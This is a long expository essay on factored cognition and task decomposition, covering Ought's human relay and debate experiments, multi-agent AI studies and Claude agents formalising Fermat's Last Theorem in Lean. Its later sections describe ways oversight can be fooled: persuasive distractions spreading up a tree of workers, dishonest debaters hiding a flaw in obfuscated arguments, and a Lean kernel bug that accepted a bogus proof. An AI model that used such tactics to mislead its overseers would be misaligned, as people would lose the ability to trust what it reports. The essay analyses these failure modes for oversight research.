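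One participant remembered opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step, so reading took the whole turn. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, in a puzzle about prime numbers, somebody had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and some spent their turns tidying up. According to Ought, people usually needed several attempts to learn to help the next player make progress instead of getting as far as they could themselves.

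Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than ordinary work. It had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Some volunteers could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so it is hard to know which failures came from splitting the work.

The relay also provides little evidence about trees of workers, because it tested iteration, which is always serial, and every player could read the whole problem. Only the time limit isolated them.

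### Seeing what others have done

Mistakes can survive many readers even in work much simpler than programming. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of organising workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the iterative version, each worker saw what earlier workers had produced. In the parallel version, each worker did the whole job alone, rather than a separate subtask, and the researchers then used votes to pick or assemble a result.

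| Task | Workers who saw earlier work | Workers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture (average rating of the final text, out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Suggesting company names (average rating of all names, out of 10) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Reading blurred text (words correct) | 65% | 62% |

The picture descriptions improved mainly because they got longer, averaging 336 characters against 241. The difference for blurred text could easily be chance.

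When workers named companies, seeing earlier suggestions raised the average rating but seemed to narrow their ideas. The first worker to name an online chat company put "chat" in all five suggestions, and so did the next two. Workers who didn't see earlier suggestions came up with the best-rated name for four of the six companies.

Early mistakes did the most harm with the blurred text. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." By the eighth worker, the chain's version began "Please do ask", which made some sense, and eight more workers hardly changed it. The final version had 30 per cent of the words right, while several people working alone read the passage almost perfectly. Little and colleagues suggest starting several chains in parallel and continuing only the best one. In a relay like Ought's, a second team starting from a blank page might have avoided the faulty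 line that 41 players passed on.

### Trees that grew too large

Ought tested recursion with its Mosaic prototype. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, and each person had 90 seconds per workspace.

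Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. To keep trees small, it also used "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that a tree could clearly handle and left the doubtful ones to the other participants.

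In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and had them judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, people don't need to rebuild that ability from small pieces.

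In the new game, two experts read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it. One was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and could ask the experts up to six questions. The experts again gave two answers to each question, and another judge chose between them in the same way.

These trees also grew. After more than two months, one had still not produced a verdict, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments from 42 subquestions. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts agreed on a single branch to explore and conceded the rest, much as debaters pursue one line of argument.

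Ought had expected players to learn through practice how to question the experts well. But many of their tactics worked only for this game, so Ought decided that its own staff would have to devise more general strategies. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that splitting the judging into pieces worked reliably, even for music reviews.

### One step of an argument at a time

The next experiment supplied a finished argument, so judges no longer had to think of questions. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and write a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. A judge then saw a single step, without the review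 or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The argument passed only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining judges' estimates, stepwise judging accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. This result looks promising because Ought cared most about keeping false claims out, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the data.

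The settings were also unusual, because a step failed if roughly its harshest judge gave it less than a 23 per cent chance. Ought also tried a more ordinary rule, under which a step failed if its lower-quartile estimate was 50 per cent or less. With that rule, nine false claims got through and 12 true ones did not. The rule mattered so much because judges often disagreed about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent even when the claim at that step was false.

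Isolated judges did catch some bad steps. Nine of the arguments for false claims contained a step with a lower-quartile estimate below 25 per cent, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. They were much worse at noticing what was missing. In this simplified example, the claim at the top is false:

```
The reviewer is glad that the film's political message
has reached the world despite a ban in China.
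├── The review stresses the film's politics.
├── The review stresses its criticism of Communism.
├── The review describes the political reaction to it.
└── The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading
    despite the ban.
```

All four supporting statements can be true without making the claim true, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and the review had no sentence to quote. Missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got past the judges.

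Quotations could also mislead out of context. Judges saw that one review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support a claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without a single sentence of praise, so a short quotation doesn't show that the critic liked it.

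Anyone can check a single step of repeated squaring by redoing it. But deciding whether four remarks about a film justify a fifth takes judgement, and the person deciding may need the context that isolation removes.

The experiment couldn't show whether deeper trees work better. Arguments with subclaims did slightly better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim, but the difference was too small to mean much. Some judges also had more text to read when there were subclaims. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited the format, so the results may not apply to other claims.

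### Plans made in advance

Very short contributions can work when somebody has designed the pieces beforehand. Cascade, a system that organises large collections of items into categories, uses online workers who may each spend as little as 20 seconds. On three datasets, its categories were 80 to 90 per cent as good as those of experts. It took six times as much labour as the experts did, but because many people could work at once, the job could take as little as five minutes.

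A fixed plan is less useful when doing the work changes what needs to be done. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. Suppose a team is building an online shop, and one worker discovers that the payment company doesn't accept foreign cards. The team may now need a different payment company, different prices and a different checkout page. A worker assigned only the checkout page won't know this, and the plan, written a week earlier, doesn't include a task for telling them.

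People lose context even when they are free to share it. Bernstein's lecture slides *Crowdsourcing* include Catherine Cramton's study of 13 teams whose members worked in different places. The members failed to communicate and retain information about context, and Cramton treats this lack of mutual knowledge as a central problem for such teams. In a tree of isolated workers, whoever writes a subquestion has to guess what context the next worker will need.

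Kasparov's win over the online chess team, which Segerie cites against factored cognition, is weak evidence. Kasparov would have beaten almost any of the team's members individually, so his win doesn't even show that they played worse together than they would have alone.

### A textbook exercise for people who haven't read the book

None of these experiments required anyone to learn a new subject, but Stuhlmüller's hard case, an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, would. Suppose the exercise is to show that every finite integral domain is a field. Roughly, an integral domain is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which two non-zero elements never multiply to zero. A field also allows division by anything except zero. A worker new to these terms can ask for the definitions and read them in a minute.

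If we multiply every element by any non-zero element a, no two of the products are equal, because if ab = ac then a(b − c) = 0, so b = c. There are only finitely many elements, so the products must include all of them, including 1. The element that gave 1 is the reciprocal of a, so we can divide by a. For example, with remainders after division by 7, multiplying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. The 1 comes from 3 × 5, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5.

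Someone who learned the definitions a few minutes ago could check every line of the proof, but thinking of multiplying everything by a is much harder. A student who has worked through fifty exercises on remainders has probably noticed that multiplication shuffles them. Workers in a larger tree might rediscover this if one group tried small examples and reported what they saw. But that group would have to recognise that the shuffling was worth reporting without knowing what the report was for.

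Definitions also build on one another. If each definition used three earlier ones and this went back five levels, tracing one definition to its origins would take 364 lookups. Storing answers across the tree would reduce this to one lookup per definition, or at most 40 for a chapter with 40 definitions.

Ought built a prototype called Affable that could store and reuse what people did. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested it on the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computation. Ought reported that once a person had worked through two short expressions, the software could evaluate all others without help. Those two examples had covered every rule it needed. A feel for algebra may not reduce to a short list of rules, in which case a tree would have much less to store.

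A small group's failure on such an exercise would also leave open whether factored cognition works, because a far larger tree of AI workers with stored answers could solve a problem that a dozen people might never solve in 15-minute pieces. A success by a small group would still be strong evidence for factored cognition.

### Do people split problems badly?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such experiments were hardly necessary, because ordinary working life already shows that people are bad at splitting problems. He called the argument a deliberately one-sided statement of intuition.

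One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects that an owner with legal training would write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries and would profit from solving it, but they have found no general solution. An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described hardware projects in which the best answer to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, a solution that someone assigned only the laser would not have found.

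Wentworth also had an account from a participant in the relay, who said players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. If so, some of the four solutions did not come from splitting the problem. But on one problem, Prize Strings, players quickly built on earlier work and reached the right answer.

Wentworth accepts that many problems split well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. The worry is that aligning AI involves a great many subproblems, and even one that people cannot split without missing something crucial could ruin the result. If there were 1,000 subproblems and each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them did would be about 37 per cent.

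That calculation assumes every failure is final. Workers in a tree can look for another way to divide the larger problem, or give the part they can't split to an expert or a trained model, as Ought did with its oracles. In oversight, the supervisors would then need a way to judge the expert's answer, but judging it may be easier to split than producing it. Wentworth's argument is strongest where neither the work nor its evaluation can be split.

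Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether evidence from companies applies to HCH, the idealised tree in which a person consults copies of themselves. Copies of one person largely share the same interests, unlike employees. Employees are also too expensive for a company to keep adding coordinators, whereas labour in HCH is free and unlimited. According to economic theories of the firm, most inefficiency comes from conflicting interests, and there would be very little without them. Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but thought that Wentworth had not explained why it would fail in the same ways as companies.

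Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people often have a common goal and little internal politics, but still have plenty of trouble coordinating. People who want the same thing may not know how much a request will burden somebody else. Early in the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do, although they trusted one another. They then agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Most of the negotiation stopped, because members could now tell from the price how much their risks burdened the others. Free labour might help, since a tree could assign extra workers to estimate such burdens.

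Unlimited labour also increases the risk that a persuasive distraction will spread through the tree. Even if every worker means well, one deep in the tree might ignore the question and send back an urgent-sounding argument about something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, worker after worker will pass it upwards. If only one worker in a million did this, a tree of a billion would still produce a thousand such messages, and those that reached the top would be the ones people found hardest to resist, whether or not they were true.

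Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, thought small groups of people were a poor guide to very large trees of AI workers. A hundred rounds of amplification could approximate a tree far larger than any company, and a tree that size could use methods no company has been able to try. If one model plays every worker, developers also have to find a good way for the workers to cooperate only once, while a company has to teach it to each employee.

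Wentworth was willing to grant the point about shared methods, and said that testing it on people should be a high priority if proposals depend on it. Wentworth found the point about size less convincing, because real organisations seem to work worse as they grow, and there is no evidence yet that this reverses at some enormous size.

The relay can't show which of them is right, because both expected it to go badly. Before the first game, Shah predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take Shah alone, and might never be solved, but would have been considerably more hopeful about 30-minute turns. A better test would give a group months of practice with an agreed way of splitting problems, then compare its results with those of its members working alone.

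## What happens when AI systems split a task among themselves?

Ought's longest relay had 41 players, but AI models can supply thousands of workers. Experiments since 2018 range from trees of toy questions to a team of 1,000 agents (AI models that use software tools and act over many steps).

### Shuffles and novels

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used amplification to train a model on five puzzles. One was to work out where an item ends up after 64 items are shuffled the same way up to 63 times. The other four were to find the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label on the tree that contains a given point.

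A short program took the human's place and split each question. For the shuffles, it roughly halved the number of shuffles each time. Suppose one shuffle moves an item from place 1 to place 3, from 3 to 8, from 8 to 6, from 6 to 4, and from 4 back to 1. The program would split a question about seven shuffles like this:

```
Where does 1 go after 7 shuffles?        8
├── Where does 1 go after 3 shuffles?    6
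├── Where does 6 go after 3 shuffles?    3
└── Where does 3 go after 1 shuffle?     8
```

The 6 in the second subquestion is the answer to the first, so nobody can ask the second until the first is answered. If workers split every question down to single shuffles, 63 shuffles would take 63 lookups in a row. Training shortens the chain, because once the model can answer questions about 31 shuffles directly, a question about 63 takes only three subquestions.

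As with adding up a list, the chain of steps comes from the method. Workers could instead make a table of where all 64 items go after two shuffles, use it to make a table for four, and keep doubling until they have a table for 32 after five rounds.

The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Its training used the splitting program 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. But the amplified system needed several right answers to produce one, so it was slightly less accurate on each new level of questions than the model was on the level below, and these small errors built up. Since the program supplied every split, the experiment couldn't show whether anyone could find good splits for a realistic task.

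OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) involved a realistic task and human judgements. A model built up summaries of whole books from summaries of short passages. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but a person judging one step had to read only the short text that the model was summarising. The work was partly serial, because the model also received its summaries of what came before each passage so that it could follow the story.

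People who had read the books rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5 per cent received a six, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and about 15 per cent received a five. Many read like lists of events, with little sense of how one led to another.

### One agent or several, on the same budget

Most later research on AI teams tests whether a team does better than one agent with the same amount of computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of six sets of test tasks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five ways of organising the work. There were 260 combinations instead of 270 because one model was no longer available for two of the test sets.

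In the simplest arrangement, one agent did everything. Agents in an independent team worked without communicating, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralised team had an orchestrator, an agent that handed out subtasks, checked the results and combined them. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchanged messages over several rounds. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its workers could also message one another. All five arrangements used the same prompts and tools, but each agent in a team got fewer rounds of work than an agent working alone.

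The table gives average scores, where 1 would mean that every task succeeded. The scores with two decimal places come from percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Test | Type of task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.55 | 0.631 |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 |
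| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 0.629 | 0.56 | 0.621 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 0.318 | 0.21 | 0.319 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.506 |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.278 |

Every kind of team beat the single agent on Finance-Agent but lost to it on PlanCraft. Decentralised teams scored 0.609 on Finance-Agent and 0.332 on PlanCraft, while hybrid teams scored 0.604 and 0.346.

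On Finance-Agent, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and used up its turns before it had researched much. In a centralised team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the business. They could work at the same time, and an orchestrator then combined their findings.

PlanCraft was different. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was needed.

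Workers passing notes could easily complete a chain of only three steps, so the trace doesn't show that the task is hard to split. The team spent a limited budget on messages that took more work than the task itself.

Kim and colleagues rated Finance-Agent and PlanCraft about equally complex, so they attribute the contrast between the two results to sequential dependence. But the tests also differed in how well one agent did alone. Across the study, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 0.45. Single agents scored below this level on Finance-Agent and above it on PlanCraft, so this pattern would also predict a gain on Finance-Agent and a loss on PlanCraft.

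A single-agent score above 0.45 would not predict such a large loss on PlanCraft. Single agents also scored above 0.45 on Workbench and SWE-bench Verified, where centralised teams did only 1 and 3 per cent worse, compared with 50 per cent worse on PlanCraft. Serial structure may explain the rest of the loss, but the study would need more than one strongly serial test to establish this.

The software results are weaker evidence. All four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent on SWE-bench Verified, and results on Terminal-Bench were mixed. Each combination had only 20 tasks on these two tests, so a typical score could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Averages over eight models are more reliable, but most of the differences were small.

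### What the errors and the formula mean

Kim and colleagues use two measures of how much teams amplify errors. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Across all six tests, independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. For the trace-level measure, they use the agents' recorded output to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. This measure is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams.

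The figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. It is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work, because independent agents never communicate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. The trace-level measure also had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams. There is more direct evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. For example, agents in centralised teams left out necessary context 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 24.1 per cent in independent teams.

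Kim and colleagues also fitted a 20-parameter formula to predict how well a combination would do. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A formula using only ability, tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination added little.

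The full formula was better at choosing a team structure. It picked the best of the five for 87 per cent of the left-out combinations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. But these combinations came from the same six tests, and predicting scores on a new kind of task was much harder. The results may help a developer with a similar task choose between one agent and a team, but they don't establish a general rule about which tasks can be split.

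The conclusions are also limited because Kim and colleagues describe the budget both as an equal number of rounds and as an equal number of tokens. Equal tokens are hard to reconcile with their finding that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, even though the two had almost the same average score.

On either description, the study tests how best to use a fixed amount of computation. The idea behind factored cognition is that adding workers, and therefore computation, can achieve what no single worker could. An experiment that gives several agents the same total computation as one agent cannot test that idea.

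The same caution applies to the study's warning about large teams. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts that ten agents would take about 157 turns in total, compared with about seven for one agent. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little room to reason. That limit can change if the budget grows with the team. Agents can also write to a shared record so that they don't all have to message one another.

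A team can be worth using even if it does slightly worse than one agent, because it can cost less. *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, in The Decoder, reports Anthropic's results for a team in which an expensive model, Claude Fable 5, made the plan and a cheaper one, Sonnet 5, carried it out. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, the team achieved 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance at 46 per cent of the cost. On a software test, Sonnet 5 did the work and consulted Fable 5 about once per task, which gave about 92 per cent of Fable 5's performance at 63 per cent of the cost.

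### A million moves without a mistake

A long chain of steps is likely to contain a mistake even when each step is easy. Suppose a worker gets each step right with probability 0.999 and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting all 1,000 steps right in a 1,000-step chain is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a million steps, it is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues overcame this problem on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of discs of different sizes has to be moved from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

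Each AI worker made only one move. It received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and returned its move and the new position. The rule was to move the smallest disc to the next peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the remaining turns to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disc. No worker needed to know how the sequence of moves had begun or how much of it was left.

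Several workers attempted each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was a certain number of votes ahead. Suppose each worker is right with probability p, all wrong workers give the same answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k right ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one, because it has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones. Every sequence in which the right answer wins can be paired with its reverse in this way, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

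If p is 0.999, the odds are 999ᵏ to 1:

| Lead needed | Odds that the right answer wins a vote | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 999 to 1 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 votes | 998,001 to 1 | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 997 million to 1 | 99.9% |

Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 999, so a chain 1,000 times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. With a lead of three, the workers would give about 3.15 million answers, or just over three per move.

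Voting takes less computation when the steps are small. A worker that had to make 1,000 moves before a vote would get them all right only 37 per cent of the time, much less often than it would get a single move right. Each attempt would also take 1,000 times as much computation.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, and required a lead of three votes. They discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to contain mistakes. The system made every move correctly, which is strong evidence that workers with almost no context can complete a very long chain of steps. The voters on one move could work at the same time, but each move had to wait for the one before.

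However, Meyerson and colleagues gave the workers the algorithm, so the experiment did not test whether the workers could come up with it. Stuhlmüller had argued in 2018 that a tree of workers can run a program, and the experiment showed that unreliable workers can do so in practice.

The Tower of Hanoi is not an inherently serial problem, because the number of a move is enough to determine which disc to move. Counting from the smallest disc, the disc's position in order of size is one more than the number of times the move number can be halved before it becomes odd. For move 12, two halvings give 6 and then 3, so the third-smallest disc moves. Similar arithmetic gives the positions of all the discs, so a million workers who knew it could write out the whole solution at the same time.

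Voting also requires that workers are usually right and that their mistakes are mostly independent. If a confusing step leads 60 per cent of workers to the same wrong answer and the other 40 per cent are right, the right answer has only about a 23 per cent chance of being the first to lead by three votes. Requiring a larger lead would reduce that chance. One such step could ruin a chain of a million steps, and such mistakes seem likely when every worker is a copy of the same model.

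The system must also be able to detect when two answers agree. In the Tower of Hanoi, two workers who make the same move write down the same thing, but two workers' summaries of the same chapter almost never match word for word. Somebody would have to judge which summary is better, and that judgement could be wrong too.

### Teams that formalise mathematics

Mathematical proofs are much less uniform than the Tower of Hanoi, but a computer can still check every step. To formalise a proof, people or AI systems rewrite it in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. The rewritten proof must include even the obvious steps that human readers could fill in for themselves.

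Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised a famously difficult proof in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of the first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

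DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the first attempts to split work among AI agents failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of what others had done, duplicated work, and stopped working together effectively. The players in Ought's relay had similar trouble with long notes.

The project recovered when the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. An agent could split a theorem into parts, and others could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Each theorem's statement and proof were in separate files, so agents could work on different proofs without editing the same text. They could also search descriptions of existing theorems to find ones to reuse.

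Agents spend much less time waiting for one another when theorems are stated separately from their proofs. In Lean, an agent can use a theorem in another proof before anyone has proved it, as long as the theorem has been stated exactly. One agent can prove that A implies B while another proves that B implies C, although a reader would follow the two proofs in order. Recorded remainders in a chain of squarings likewise let agents work on different steps at the same time. Wiles's proof supplied many of the intermediate results that the agents needed.

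We therefore can't infer much from the number of theorems about how long the work had to take. If each theorem depended on two others and none was used twice, 29,500 theorems would form a tree about 15 levels deep, but if each depended only on the one before it, they would form a chain 29,500 levels deep. The depth of a real proof is somewhere in between, and some levels take far longer than others.

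Writing the statements involved more waiting. An agent can't build on a theorem until somebody has settled exactly what it claims, and a small mistake in a statement can waste the work of everyone who relies on it. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they found several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records one agent's relief on the first day when a statement it had been waiting for was accepted.

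The agents also had to discover some dependencies as they worked, and a plan fixed on the first day would have got both these and the time estimates wrong. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's plan relied on a false claim about denominators, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the fourth, an agent found that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on Ribet's theorem, a deep result expected to take months. At the start of the fifth, the shared plan estimated one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, but the agents finished it that evening.

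### From dozens of agents to a thousand

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with a much larger team and without Prove2Me. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

One lead agent had 999 helpers. The lead had to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers could ask it about anything unclear. If the lead had spent one minute on each helper, a single round of assignments would have taken more than 16 hours. But the agents also had a shared database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so a helper could find out what others were doing without asking the lead.

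Each agent worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them. Each also had its own virtual machine. In earlier trials with 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out. Agents with logically independent tasks may still have to wait for the same computer.

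The second team finished about nine times as fast as the first, but this doesn't measure what the extra agents contributed. The second team also ran a newer model, and much of the hardest planning was done before it began. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

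The agents filled in the gaps between the milestones without human direction. This was more than Meyerson and colleagues' workers had to do, because the agents had no rule for proving each statement and had to find the smaller steps themselves. Martin describes no guidance beyond the materials, the two roles and 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

The start-up Axiom Math also had many agents work in parallel when it formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's staff set up only a loose hierarchy and that the agents themselves found tasks they could do in parallel. The company had doubted that this would work, because the whole library has to use compatible definitions. Two agents can choose different sensible definitions of the same term and produce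 proofs that don't fit together.

### A checker in place of a vote

If the proofs of the 29,500 theorems each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. But Lean rejects proofs that contain a gap, and the agent then has to try again. A mistake therefore takes time to fix but does not spread to the proofs that rely on that theorem.

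A reliable checker is also more powerful than a vote, because the agents don't have to be right most of the time or make different mistakes from one another. If an agent finds a valid proof in only one of every ten attempts, it needs ten attempts on average, and the checker will identify the valid one. In a vote, the nine failures could outnumber the valid proof.

The checker also means that nobody has to read the whole proof. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the logic, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and expressed full confidence in it the next day.

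Lean's kernel can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short bogus proof of the theorem, which Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. Anthropic had two independent programs check the August proof.

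Even a correct kernel checks only that a proof is valid, not that the theorem is the one people wanted. An agent could prove a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but leaves out a condition, and Lean would accept it. A wrong intermediate statement matters less. If it is false, the agents won't be able to prove it, and if it is true but useless, it won't help them reach the final theorem. For the August proof, Anthropic therefore used a program to confirm that the final statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If no trusted version exists, someone has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

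## How do errors hide when a claim is split into many parts?

Arguments about physics, medicine or policy have no proof checker like Lean. People can often say only that a step is probably right, and an argument made of many such steps can still reach a false conclusion.

### Debates that the honest side could not win

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, such as the motion of a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judge knew too little physics to solve the problem alone.

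Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks. For example, dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, so debaters had to decide in advance what they meant.

One tactic survived, in which a dishonest debater built a long argument out of plausible claims. The honest debater was sure the conclusion was wrong but could not say which claim was at fault, and the dishonest debater did not need to know either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

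An example from formal logic shows how a dishonest debater can hide an error. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle, with an even chance of being true. To argue for F, the dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can then split both claims in a similar way, using other uncertain statements. After seven rounds there are 128 claims. Only one is false, and each has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the false one.

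The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is wrong without finding the flaw, just as a calculation can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Dividing 2²⁰⁸ by 209 leaves a remainder of 36. If 209 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 209 must have smaller factors. A short search finds 11 and 19. A similar test quickly shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

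Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. They divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges and claim of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, because the smaller of the number's two prime factors must be in one of the ranges. But an honest debater who could reliably name the range, and then the right part of that range, and so on, would soon have factored the number.

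Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than following a proof that the number isn't prime. They found no similar way to tell the arguments apart in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments contained about 30 claims each when less than half of either had been written out. The debaters' estimates for individual claims differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100 per cent against 96. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

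This problem especially affects experts when they know something from experience. A physicist may see that an answer is wrong because hundreds of similar problems have worked out differently. To persuade a layperson, the physicist has to write a much longer argument from simpler principles, and may be no better than anyone else at finding mistakes in that kind of argument.

### One false claim in a hundred

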